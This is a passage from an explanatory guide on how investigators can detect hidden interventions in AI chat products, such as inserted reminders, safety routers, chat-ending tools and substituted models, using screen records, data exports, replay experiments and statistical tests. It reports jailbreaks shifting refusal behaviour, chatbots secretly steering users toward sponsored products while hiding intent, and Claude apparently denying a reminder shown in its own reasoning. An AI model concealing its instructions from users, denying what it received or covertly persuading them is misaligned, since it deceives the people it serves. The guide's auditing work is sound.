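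Leaving and refusing are different behaviors. In up to 13 percent of the real conversations, a model left without having refused anything. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, made Qwen models refuse less but leave more. With certain jailbreaks, the estimated rate of leaving without a refusal rose from at most 2 percent to as much as 34 percent. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that outside software closed a chat just because the model had been cooperating until then.

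None of these rates can be taken as the rate at which Claude ends chats. Claude's tool is worded differently, requires a warning and is meant only as a last resort, and BailBench contains no abusive users, the main group Anthropic had in mind. A later study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), used BailBench as a welfare check, with 16,300 conversations for each version of a model and harmless prompts as a control. It kept the benchmark's format of a single prompt followed by a question, so it doesn't test abusive users either. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that there is no public data on how often Claude's tool is used.

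### Transcripts that stop early

Ending chats removes whatever would have followed, mostly from the most hostile chats. Suppose a researcher collects 200 chats in which users insult a chatbot, to find out how often the model eventually insults them back. Without a tool that ends chats, it would do so in 20 of them, always after the eighth insult. If the tool ends half of the chats at the fifth insult, regardless of the model's behavior, the researcher will find about 10 cases. If it instead ends the chats in which the model is closest to insulting the user, the researcher may find none.

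Statisticians call this problem *informative censoring*, which means that records end early for reasons connected to what the researcher wants to measure. The researcher's count of insults would be accurate for the product, whose users did see fewer of them, but wrong for the underlying model, which might behave much worse in an app without a tool for ending conversations.

The missing messages can matter because some failures appear only after prolonged pressure. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3-27B was substantially more likely to break rules after a user had rejected its answers seven times. A transcript that ended at the fourth rejection would not show this. Gemma isn't Claude, and rejecting an answer is much milder than abuse, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if Claude's closed chats had continued, but it is a reason not to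 assume that the rest would have resembled the beginning.

Ending conversations can also bias a sample of long chats. Claude isn't supposed to close a chat when the user may be at risk, so a collection of long hostile conversations could include an unusually high share of people in crisis. A researcher who didn't know about the exception might conclude that hostility toward a chatbot is a sign of mental illness.

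Users' actions after an ending also complicate the count. If a user starts a new chat, one hostile episode appears in the records as two shorter ones. Editing an earlier message creates a branch, and a data set that keeps only the latest branch may omit both the abuse and the ending. In either case, users would look less persistent than they were.

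## Collecting evidence from the screen, the data and the model

Evidence of an intervention can disappear quickly. A deleted answer may leave only an apology behind, and an investigator can't ask more questions in a closed chat. Investigators should ask the chatbot about an odd reply only after collecting the other evidence, though most people think of asking first. The question becomes part of the conversation, so it can influence every later reply, and it may itself trigger a filter.

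The order below puts short-lived evidence first and the model's own account at the end.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the screen | Text that appears and then vanishes, notices, the selected model | Anything the product does without changing the display |
| 2. Save what the server sends to the browser | The name of the answering model, the reason an answer stopped, text the page doesn't display | Text that the company's servers add and never send to the browser |
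| 3. Export the account's data | Messages marked as hidden, model names, earlier branches of a chat | Anything the company leaves out of exports |
| 4. Read interface notes and displayed reasoning | A switch the product discloses, a mention of added text | Whether the mention is accurate |
| 5. Compare dated versions of published prompts | Changes to the standing instructions | Unpublished instructions, including the wording of reminders |
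| 6. Ask the model | Leads to check against the other sources | Very little by itself |

### How often people notice

Many interventions are never investigated because most people don't notice hidden instructions at work. In *GenAI Advertising* (also known as *Ads that Talk Back*), Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked ads into its replies and had 179 people use either it or an ad-free version. In each group shown ads, 67 to 88 percent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. People rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads.

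Some participants had a "Sponsored" link below the replies, and about half of them said they hadn't noticed it. Hardly anyone clicked on it. Several people asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports larger experiments with newer models. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When they secretly instructed the chatbot to push those books, 61.2 percent of its users chose one, compared with 22.4 percent of search engine users. Only 22.3 percent of the chatbot's users noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 14.6 percent noticed, and 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book.

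The researchers then scored how well people could identify the promoted books, giving a zero to anyone who noticed nothing. Accuracy averaged 17.9 percent, and was 9.5 percent when the chatbot hid its intent. Even with a warning and visible labels, it reached only 35.1 percent.

The scores were low mainly because few people suspected anything. Those who noticed the chatbot's pushing were right about 80 percent of the products they named. But when a search engine merely placed sponsored books near the top, the few people who suspected bias were right only 24.4 percent of the time, close to chance. Users' suspicions therefore seem more reliable when the steering is strong.

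Both studies are about shopping and advertising, and a warm chatbot that suddenly turns cold may be easier to notice than a slanted book recommendation. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that there was no intervention.

### The screen and the browser

A screen recording should start before the user presses send, and show the selected model and the time. DeepSeek deleted some of its answers within two seconds, so a user who takes a screenshot after noticing a deletion will miss the answer.

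Copying a chat into a document is a poor substitute for exporting it. In *I Copied a Google AI Studio Session by Hand*, nomuraya (2026) compared a copied chat with its exported data file and found that the copy was missing 68 percent of the data. The missing parts included the system prompt, which nomuraya had written, and the ends of long replies that the page had hidden behind a "Show more" button.

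The next step is to save the data behind the page. Ordinary browsers have developer tools that list what a page sends and receives. An investigator should open them before sending the message, since they may not record earlier activity. The saved file can contain login details, which the investigator needs to remove before sharing it. Ablove and colleagues used this kind of data to distinguish DeepSeek's blocked answers from normal ones that looked similar on the screen.

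Developer tools can also reveal text that the page has received but doesn't fully display. When noperator asked Claude to research the causes of the First World War, the task's title ended in unexpected words that the page cut off. The browser's tools showed the full title, which continued with text about turning system update warnings back on in Windows and macOS. A screenshot would have preserved only the first few of those words. The full title still doesn't establish where the text came from. It could have come from a fault, a web page the tool had read, or something else.

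Sometimes the useful evidence is in the program on the user's computer. Malwarebytes describes how a developer known as Thereallo reverse-engineered Claude Code in June 2026. The program could turn an ordinary line giving the date into a hidden marker for Anthropic's servers, depending on the user's time zone and the address the program was set to contact. Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* reports that the program added no marker when it contacted Anthropic's servers directly, and that Anthropic acknowledged the code and promised to remove it.

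Thereallo could find this marker because the program added it before the text left the user's computer. If Anthropic's servers had made the same change after the message arrived, the computer would have held no trace of it. The reminders in Claude's apps may well work that way. A browser record with no added text is therefore good evidence that the browser added nothing, but it is almost no help in determining what the model received.

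### Hidden messages in exported chats

Users can export their ChatGPT data from the settings. The export includes their conversations and *metadata*, which is information about each message, such as its time and the model that wrote it. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*.

Outsiders who write software for reading these files have documented many of the labels in them. The labels most relevant to hidden interventions come from *Data Models*, the documentation of a program that converts ChatGPT exports, and Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*:

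| Label in the export | What it marks | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| `weight` of 0.0 | A message that the chat doesn't display | Ordinary technical messages have it too |
| Author `system` | Context that the product generated | It may have nothing to do with safety |
| `user_editable_context` | The user's custom instructions | The user wrote them, perhaps long ago |
| `thoughts` | The model's reasoning | It may contain only part of the reasoning |
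| `model_slug` | The model that wrote a particular message | It is sometimes absent |

An export also has a `default_model_slug` for the whole conversation. A single rerouted reply might not change it, so an investigator who suspects rerouting should look at the label on the individual message.

A hidden message in an export is good evidence that the product stored text the user couldn't see. The investigator has to read the message to learn whether it is a safety instruction or something trivial. *Data Models* lists no message type for the safety summaries that OpenAI announced in 2026, so ChatGPT may have used a summary even if the export doesn't contain one.

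OpenAI may not have written the hidden text, either, because other companies can build small apps that run inside ChatGPT and send messages to the model. In *Widget-originated ui/message now renders full message text in transcript (previously hidden)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer of one such app describes putting a large block of background information in a message. The user originally didn't see it, apparently because it was labeled `is_visually_hidden_from_conversation`. After a change to ChatGPT, the whole block appeared on the website as if the user had written it, but it stayed hidden in the phone apps. Opening the same chat on a second device is easy and could expose such a message.

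Programs that make exports easier to read may remove the evidence. The converter that *Data Models* documents leaves out hidden messages by default. According to *ChatGPT Export Format*, the converter also follows only the current branch of a chat, so if the novelist edited a message after an odd reply, the converted file could omit that reply. An investigator should work from the original file and keep an unaltered copy. Before sharing the export, they should remove the files containing the user's email address, phone number and year of birth.

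Products differ in what they export, and a company may treat hidden text in an export as a mistake. Good First Issue reproduces a bug report about an open-source chat product whose exports included system reminders, memory and reasoning that were absent from the visible chat. If the developers fix that bug, later exports will omit the hidden text even if the product inserts as much of it as before. Portable AI Memory also warns that export formats can change without notice.

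When the chat belongs to someone else, a shared link is usually better evidence than a screenshot because the page comes from the company's own server. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from such links, reports that only ChatGPT and Grok, of the five chatbots it covered, gave a time for each message. ChatGPT's links also identified the model version. *ShareChat* captured no creation times for the Claude chats, which makes it harder to match a shared Claude chat to the prompt in use on the day of the chat.

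### How users found ChatGPT's safety model

Users discovered `gpt-5-chat-safety` on September 27, 2025, through the label on individual messages. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* examined 48 exchanges from one tester and published the data.

In the data, `is_autoswitcher_enabled` was "true", so automatic switching was on. `auto_switcher_race_winner` was "autoswitcher", which seems to mean that the switcher's choice had prevailed. `model_slug` gave the name of the model that answered. This name came from OpenAI's own system, so users could identify the model without judging the tone of a reply or trusting the chatbot's description of itself.

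Nick Turley's statement on September 28 confirmed only some of what users had concluded:

| Conclusion | Evidence in the data | Turley's statement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT switched models automatically | The two entries about the switcher | Confirmed |
| It could switch for a single message | Different model names within the chats | Confirmed |
| The replacement was called `gpt-5-chat-safety` | The name itself | Mentioned a version of GPT-5 for sensitive contexts, without naming it |
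| Harmless affection or questions about a persona could cause a switch | Examples from one tester | Mentioned only "sensitive and emotional topics" |
| OpenAI wanted to discourage relationships with the chatbot | None | Not mentioned |

The name also leaves open what the model was. It could have been a separately trained network, or the usual GPT-5 with different instructions.

The most interesting evidence about the trigger is a pair of similar requests to the chatbot, which the tester had named "Nexus". "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. The *Analysis* treats this as concrete evidence that the router reacted to personal language. The pair does suggest that, but the second message added both praise and a name, and it came at a different point in the conversation, so the router might have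 reacted to earlier messages instead, if it considered them. The *Analysis* greatly overstates its case when it calls its evidence "irrefutable" that OpenAI was contradicting its own public statements, because the 48 exchanges establish that the switching happened but not OpenAI's reasons for it.

### Notes, displayed reasoning and old prompts

Some interface notes are easy to miss because they appear only when the user looks for them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported that in August 2025, users could see which model had answered by moving the cursor over the "Regenerate" button. An ordinary screenshot would not show this. Investigators should check each reply's menus and buttons and record what they find, because companies often redesign these controls.

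Some products also display the model's reasoning. This can be more useful than the model's answer to a direct question, because the reasoning may mention added text before anyone has suggested that it exists. But the displayed reasoning may be a summary that doesn't preserve the model's wording, so a phrase that sounds like a quotation from a reminder might not be one. Reasoning may also be missing because of a default setting. dsebastien notes in *Claude Opus 4.7* that this model's reasoning summaries are off by default and that developers can turn them on.

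The next source is the company's published prompts. An investigator needs the version for the right model and date, and the version before it. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, explains how he split Anthropic's prompt history into separate dated files so that ordinary software for tracking code changes can show what Anthropic added or removed.

For a later version of the collection, Willison has an OpenAI model summarize the changes. He doesn't trust Claude to do this because the instructions in its system prompt might influence its opinion of them. The same concern applies when an investigator pastes a suspicious transcript into Claude and asks whether Claude was following a hidden reminder.

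### The ethics reminder that Claude denied

*The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* (usize, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong when the main evidence comes from the model. usize, a blogger, tried to find out whether Claude's product added text to users' messages. The blogger sent Claude Opus 4.7 the greeting "How are you?" with its letters reversed, expecting that an automatic filter might flag it as suspicious. Claude's displayed reasoning included the sentence "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically, but there's nothing harmful here."

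usize hadn't mentioned a reminder. But when usize asked about it in the next message, Claude replied that there was no ethics alert. The same thing happened in a second session. usize then showed Claude a screenshot of its own reasoning, and Claude answered "Ah, got me! :D" and began to discuss its system prompt, before suggesting that the reminder might have been a hallucination after all.

In another test, the displayed reasoning seemed to mention that users weren't supposed to know about the reminder. usize told Claude that it had leaked part of the contents, and the chat closed. From then on, when usize ran tests of this kind, the chat immediately switched from Opus 4.7 to the older Sonnet 4.

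usize tried to run a control by asking about a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist. If Claude had told an equally detailed story about that, the original story would have lost most of its value. But the product moved this request to Sonnet 4 as well, even in a private chat, so there was no result for Opus 4.7.

Finally, usize had Claude read a draft of the blog post, and in its displayed reasoning Claude again treated the reminder as real. This adds very little evidence, because the draft described the reminder and Claude could have gotten the idea from there.

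### Three explanations for the denial

One explanation is that Claude concealed the reminder because it contained an instruction to do so. That would account for Claude's denials and its reasoning about what users should know. The ethics passage that users reported in 2024 also included an instruction not to mention it. usize noticed that Claude readily acknowledged that its system prompt mentioned an `ethics_reminder`, and became evasive only when one seemed to be active.

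Alternatively, the reminder may have been real but no longer in the context by the next message, so Claude would have denied it sincerely. This fits the first denial well, though usize had scrambled that question too, so the question might have triggered its own reminder.

Claude may also have made up the reminder. usize argues against this because Claude mentioned the reminder unprompted, but the idea may have come from Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) lists `ethics_reminder` among the reminders Claude can receive when a classifier fires. The version with that wording is dated November 9, months after the experiment, but jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* gives the same list for the April prompt. That analysis is AI-generated and mostly unverified, but it matches what Claude told usize about its prompt. If the prompt did list these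 reminders, Claude could easily have guessed that a strange message had triggered one.

usize also points out that the closed chat and the switch to Sonnet 4 were actions of the system, which the model couldn't have made up. That is right about the switch. The chat could have closed because of outside software or because Claude used a tool, if Opus 4.7 had one. In either case, a product can close a chat or switch models without ever having inserted a reminder, so these events support the idea that usize's messages triggered *something* but don't identify what.

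A record of the exact text Claude received would separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Reminder present when Claude mentioned it | Reminder present when Claude denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude concealed it on instruction | Yes | Yes, with an instruction not to mention it |
| It had vanished by the next message | Yes | No |
| Claude made it up | No | No |

Anthropic may have such a record, but users don't, so the best they can do is test indirectly. They could ask Claude a neutral question about added text, putting the question in the message that seems to trigger the reminder in some new chats and in the next message in others. If Claude acknowledged the text only when asked immediately, that would suggest the text was gone by the next message. If Claude denied it both times, users couldn't tell whether it was concealing a reminder or had never received one.

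usize is candid about all this. In the LessWrong version of *The first rule of ethics reminders*, the blogger calls the work exploratory and lists its limits: several sessions on one account, with no controlled replication. usize considers confabulation the main alternative and hasn't ruled it out. The explanations could also be partly right together, for instance if Claude received a real reminder and then invented some of its contents.

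### Checking what a model says about itself

An investigator can make a model's account more useful by collecting it in a way that gives it a chance to fail.

Each question should go into a new chat, because a model tends to stay consistent with an account it has already given. However, Claude's apps have settings that let it search past chats and build a memory from them, according to the Opus 4.7 prompt. If these are on, a theory about reminders from an earlier chat can turn up in the new one.

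Questions to the model should be worded neutrally. A question that names the ethics reminder gives the model both the idea and the words to describe it, and a screenshot of its earlier reasoning gives it even more. It is better to ask whether anything unusual affected the reply, without suggesting what, and to record the exact question with the answer.

The next step is the control that usize couldn't complete, which is to ask Claude about a made-up reminder. Suppose an investigator asks about the ethics reminder in 20 new chats, and Claude says in 14 of them that it received one. If Claude also reports receiving the made-up reminder in 12 of another 20 chats, the two counts are so close that its answers would be of almost no use.

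A made-up name is an imperfect control because Claude might reject it only because the system prompt lists the real name and not the made-up one. The investigator can also ask about a real reminder that should not have appeared, such as the `image_reminder` in a chat without images. If Claude reports that one just as often, it is probably repeating names from its prompt.

Agreement between independent users is most convincing when it is word for word and nobody has yet posted the text, as with the hidden passages of 2024. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that text a model repeated consistently could closely match the meaning of a real prompt they were able to check. But 26.8 percent of the 41 models they tested misnamed their own developer.

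Those errors matter when a user asks a chatbot which model is answering. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 includes the model's name, so Claude can answer by repeating it. Anthropic also warns Claude in the prompt that the user may have switched models, and that earlier messages attributed to a different model may be accurate. If the prompt did not match the model, Claude could confidently give the wrong name.

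Where a published document exists, it is the strongest check. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five of Anthropic's published system prompts with leaked versions that people had extracted or reconstructed. They measured the share of five-word sequences in each published prompt that appeared word for word in the leaked version. The share was between 76 and 94 percent for four of the models, including Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, but 38 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The lower figure could mean that the leaked version was unreliable or that the two versions came from different dates.

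Matches that high make it very unlikely that the four leaked prompts were mostly invented. But the published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, so there was nothing to check most of the leaked text against. Much of the extra text consisted of instructions for using tools. Someone could also have combined a published passage with inaccurate material. Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 prompts in all, only 31 of them official, and say they can't verify that the rest are accurate or complete.

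This check is even weaker for reminders. Their wording is unpublished, so a supposed leak could match the published description of a reminder's purpose and still have the wrong wording throughout.

Some claims are easier to test directly. When Willison compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, he took the list of Claude's tools, which included `weather_fetch`, `recipe_display_v0` and `fetch_sports_data`, from a chat with Claude. An investigator who doubts that Claude has a weather tool can ask it for a forecast and look in the browser's data for a record of the tool running.

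## Testing by comparison

Hidden text and silent weakening may leave no record in the user's browser or exported data, but an investigator can still compare the app's replies with the same model's replies elsewhere, such as through an API. If the app answers sad scenes coldly much more often, something about the app is probably responsible. But an app and an API differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with interventions.

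### The same conversation in different places

An investigator can send one conversation through the app, through the API and, if the company has published the model's weights, to a copy on their own computer, as reporters did with a DeepSeek model. They should keep everything else the same as far as possible:

- The system prompt. The investigator should add the published prompt for that model and date to the API request.
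- The model version. The name in the app's menu may not match any name in the API exactly.
- The date. Companies update models without notice, so both requests should go out at nearly the same time.
- The account. A company may have flagged one account or placed it in an experiment, so it helps to use several accounts with the same subscription.
- The sampling settings. The main one is *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Developers can often set it, but apps rarely reveal it.
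- Memory. The investigator should turn it off in the app.
- Tools. A web search in only one of the two places would give the model different text to read.

With these fixed, each comparison narrows down the cause differently:

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| App and API, with no system prompt in the API | The product affects the reply | The standing instructions alone |
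| App and API, with the published system prompt in both | Something beyond the published prompt | Unpublished instructions, hidden insertions, rerouting, different settings |
| API and a copy on one's own computer | The company's filters or servers affect the reply | A different version of the model |
| Two accounts in the same app | The company treats the accounts differently | Chance, or a flag on one account |
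| The API with and without one piece of text | That text affects the reply | Chance |

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, controlled for most of these differences. Between March and May 2026, they put the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, submitting each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other. They opened a new chat for every question and turned off memory. Their software typed the questions instead of pasting them, because one app turned long pasted questions into file attachments.

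The API's answers were more accurate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but the gap varied. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the app on a test of commonsense reasoning, while GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app on a test of social bias. The largest gap was on a test of *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. The researchers described a dispute from each person's side and checked whether the chatbot agreed with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided agreeing with both 72.6 percent of the time in the API and 44.2 percent in the app.

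Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. The API's answers to repeated questions became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the typical gap in accuracy barely moved, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures measure the size of the gap regardless of which side scored higher, so they exceed the 3.4-point average.) Changing the temperature didn't explain the gap either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't verify that the app and the API used exactly the same model.

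An app and its API normally differ, so a difference alone doesn't show that the company intervened in a particular conversation. The investigator needs to know how large the difference is on ordinary subjects. If the app scores 4 points lower than the API on ordinary questions and 25 points lower on the suspected subject, the extra 21 points need an explanation.

The direction of the gap isn't predictable. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility in the API, although one might expect the app to have stricter safeguards. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. In November 2025, a version of Grok scored about 75 in the API and 72 on the website. In another round of tests, the API still scored 75, but the website mostly scored zero. Because the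 API score hadn't changed, an update to the model behind both can't explain the difference. The website could have had new instructions, a filter or a different model.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared longer conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app and the API. In 14 scenarios, another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and support for delusions, in the API as in the app. In the app, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 had a smaller gap in the opposite direction.

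OpenAI's safety router may explain part of the GPT-4o result. The researchers ran their API tests in early October 2025, days after users discovered the router. If they ran the app tests at about the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether this happened. The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so by the tenth turn the models in the app and the API were answering different messages.

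### Replaying a conversation with and without a reminder

A replay avoids that problem by giving the model the same history every time. For the novelist's cold reply, the experiment could work like this:

1. Take the conversation up to the message about the sad scene, and keep Claude's earlier replies word for word. Models lean heavily on their own earlier replies, so even a close paraphrase could change the tone.
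2. Send it through the API with the system prompt that Anthropic had published for that model and date.
3. Prepare three versions of the last message: one as the novelist typed it, one with the reminder at the end in its tags, and one with a neutral text of the same length in the same place.
4. Generate 50 replies to each version, in random order.
5. Remove any mention of the added text, shuffle the replies, and have people who don't know which version produced them rate their warmth.

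The neutral text is there because any added text might change a reply, whatever its content. *Omni-Life* (2026) ran into this problem when testing AI assistants that watch video and have to speak up at the right moments. Reminding Gemini of its task every five seconds raised the share of moments it caught from 3.4 to 20.5 percent, but also raised unwanted remarks from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute. The paper points out that a reminder both repeats the task and gives the model a new message to respond to, so the improvement doesn't establish that the model had forgotten anything.

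The raters need precise instructions. Kirgis and colleagues had two people grade each conversation for eight behaviors, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). The research assistants also graded the app's replies as they pasted them in, so they knew where the replies came from. "Coldness" is at least as vague as the behaviors they graded. Scoring specific features as well, such as word count or whether the reply suggests talking to someone, would help.

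Suppose the raters judge 2 of the 50 replies without the reminder to be cold, 3 of the 50 with the neutral text, and 40 of the 50 with the reminder. The reminder clearly can cause coldness, and a cold reply is 20 times as likely with it as without it. But the investigator also has to consider how likely the product was to add a reminder. If they would have put the chance at 1 in 10 before seeing the reply, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69 percent. Even that is too high if rerouting or a fault could also explain the reply. If 25 of the 50 replies without the reminder were cold, chance alone could explain what happened to the novelist.

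A replay can also distinguish the effect of a reminder from ordinary drift, which tends to appear at the same point in a conversation. The investigator can repeat the experiment with only the last ten messages of the history. If replies turn cold with the reminder and stay warm without it, whether the history is short or full, the conversation's length isn't the cause.

No replay of this kind appears to have been published for any of Claude's reminders. The closest equivalents are the system prompt test by Wang and colleagues, which changed the standing instructions and not a message late in the chat, and the experiment in *Omni-Life*, which didn't involve a chat product's hidden text. Because Anthropic hasn't published its own wording, an outsider would have to test the version that users circulated, and the real reminder might have a weaker or stronger effect.

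### Statistical tests for a substituted model

An investigator who suspects that a different model is answering can test many replies together. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for developers who pay one company to run another company's open-weight model. The developer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source.

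The test relies on how closely the replies match. For any two replies to the same prompt, the developer counts the positions where both have the same token. They average this count over pairs from the trusted copy (*A*), pairs from the API (*B*), and mixed pairs with one reply from each (*C*). The test statistic, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is essentially:

*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If the same model wrote all the replies, mixed pairs should match about as often as the others, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose that, on average, two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions, two from the API match at 14, and a mixed pair matches at 9. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8.

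To find out whether chance could produce an 8, the developer pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the statistic. They do this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the random splits give 8 or more, the *p-value* is 0.01, so a difference this large would be rare if the two sources were the same.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source. With these 250 replies from each source, the test had a median *power* (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent against models that had been compressed to save memory or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap between different models, though its power fell to about 75 percent for some closely related ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services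 running Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test also picked up small amounts of extra training. When the researchers trained a model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed enough for the test to detect. The test may therefore help find permanent changes to a model. But a Wikipedia passage would be very unlikely to trigger Fable 5's original safeguard, which applied only to flagged requests, so the test wouldn't have helped there. ChatGPT's safety router could go undetected for the same reason. To catch such interventions, the prompts have to resemble the messages that supposedly trigger them.

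Another test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), uses only one API reply per prompt but typically 100 from a local copy of the model, according to *DiFR* (2025). It ranks the API's reply among the local ones by how predictable each is under the local model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end suggests that they differ.

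*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the model's official one without needing the weights, by testing the limits of each model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares an API's current output with its earlier output. It looks for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely, since even a tiny change to the model can alter which one is more likely. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's output, so an investigator could run it every day and find out roughly when a change happened, though not why.

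### When substitution tests fail

These tests are much weaker when the substitute answers only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from a compressed copy of a model with replies from the original. When 20 percent came from the compressed copy, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. A company could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, so an investigator should use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

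Honest companies can also fail a comparison test. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in two models and sent 100 prompts to several API services and to copies on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, because different hardware and software produce small differences in the calculations. Undisclosed settings cause larger differences. For example, a high temperature can lower a model's test scores, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the company had switched to a cheaper model.

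*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to handle both partial substitution and honest variation. It measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, then corrects for shifts that affect all the replies, such as an unstated temperature or a default system prompt. It counts the replies that are still at least three standard deviations more unlikely than expected. A few very unlikely replies among many normal ones suggest that another model wrote the unlikely ones.

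When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests never detected it in the settings where the paper compared them. API-TAIL's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 services that appeared honest. But it never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. Companies often reroute requests to this kind of model, as OpenAI did when it sent Codex requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. API-TAIL also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on ChatGPT or Claude.

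Some APIs return *log probabilities*, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. Cai and colleagues found these more revealing than text, but an investigator still needs a copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Better evidence could come from secure hardware that certifies which model ran. In one test with many simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced the system's output by less than 3 percent, but the company has to agree to install it.

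### Response times

A different model may write at a different speed, but speed also depends on what the model is writing. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) measured the delays between the data packets that carry a reply. For several OpenAI models, an observer could tell from the delays whether a request was easy or hard, even though the same model answered both. Some packets held several tokens and others only one, so a pause on the screen doesn't necessarily mean that the model slowed down.

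If the novelist's chatbot suddenly takes twice as long to answer, the sad scene may be harder to write, or the servers may be busy. A fairer test would be to send identical prompts to the app and the API many times, alternating between them, and compare the typical delay. Even a consistent difference could come from different servers running the same model. Slowness is more useful as a reason to look for better evidence, as it was for the Codex programmer, who then identified the model from logs.

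### How many requests a test needs

Suppose an investigator hopes to encounter Fable 5's original safeguard by sending ordinary requests. Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03 percent of traffic. The chance that a random request escapes it is 0.9997, and the chance that *n* requests in a row all escape it is 0.9997 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one affected request, the investigator needs this to fall to 0.05:

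*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000

The investigator would then probably have a few weakened replies among 10,000, with no way to tell which they were. Sending requests about the suspected subject makes far more sense. If the safeguard affects 30 percent of requests about training AI models, nine requests are enough for a 95 percent chance of encountering it. At 3 percent, about 100 are needed.

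Detecting the effect takes many more. Suppose the full model solves 80 percent of a set of problems and the weakened model solves 70 percent. The usual approximation for the number of trials in each *arm*, or group, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power. The middle part of the formula measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference. The investigator therefore needs about 290 trials with each model, or 580 in all.

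If the success rate fell from 80 to 70 percent, a test with 20 trials in each arm would on average show 16 successes against 14, and it would miss the difference roughly nine times out of ten. Twenty trials per arm would be about enough to detect a fall from 80 to 40 percent. A handful of screenshots can therefore reveal a drastic change but provides very little evidence about a moderate one.

The calculation assumes that the product weakens every request in the second arm. If it weakens only 30 percent of them, the average success rate falls from 80 to 77 percent, and the investigator needs about 2,900 trials per arm. The trials must also be independent. Asking 29 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 290 different questions, because some questions are easy for both models and others are too hard for either.

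Collecting this much from an app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services, and at that pace 2,900 trials would take more than two days. They also warn that a company's terms of service may forbid the automation such a study requires.

### Weakening without an unweakened copy

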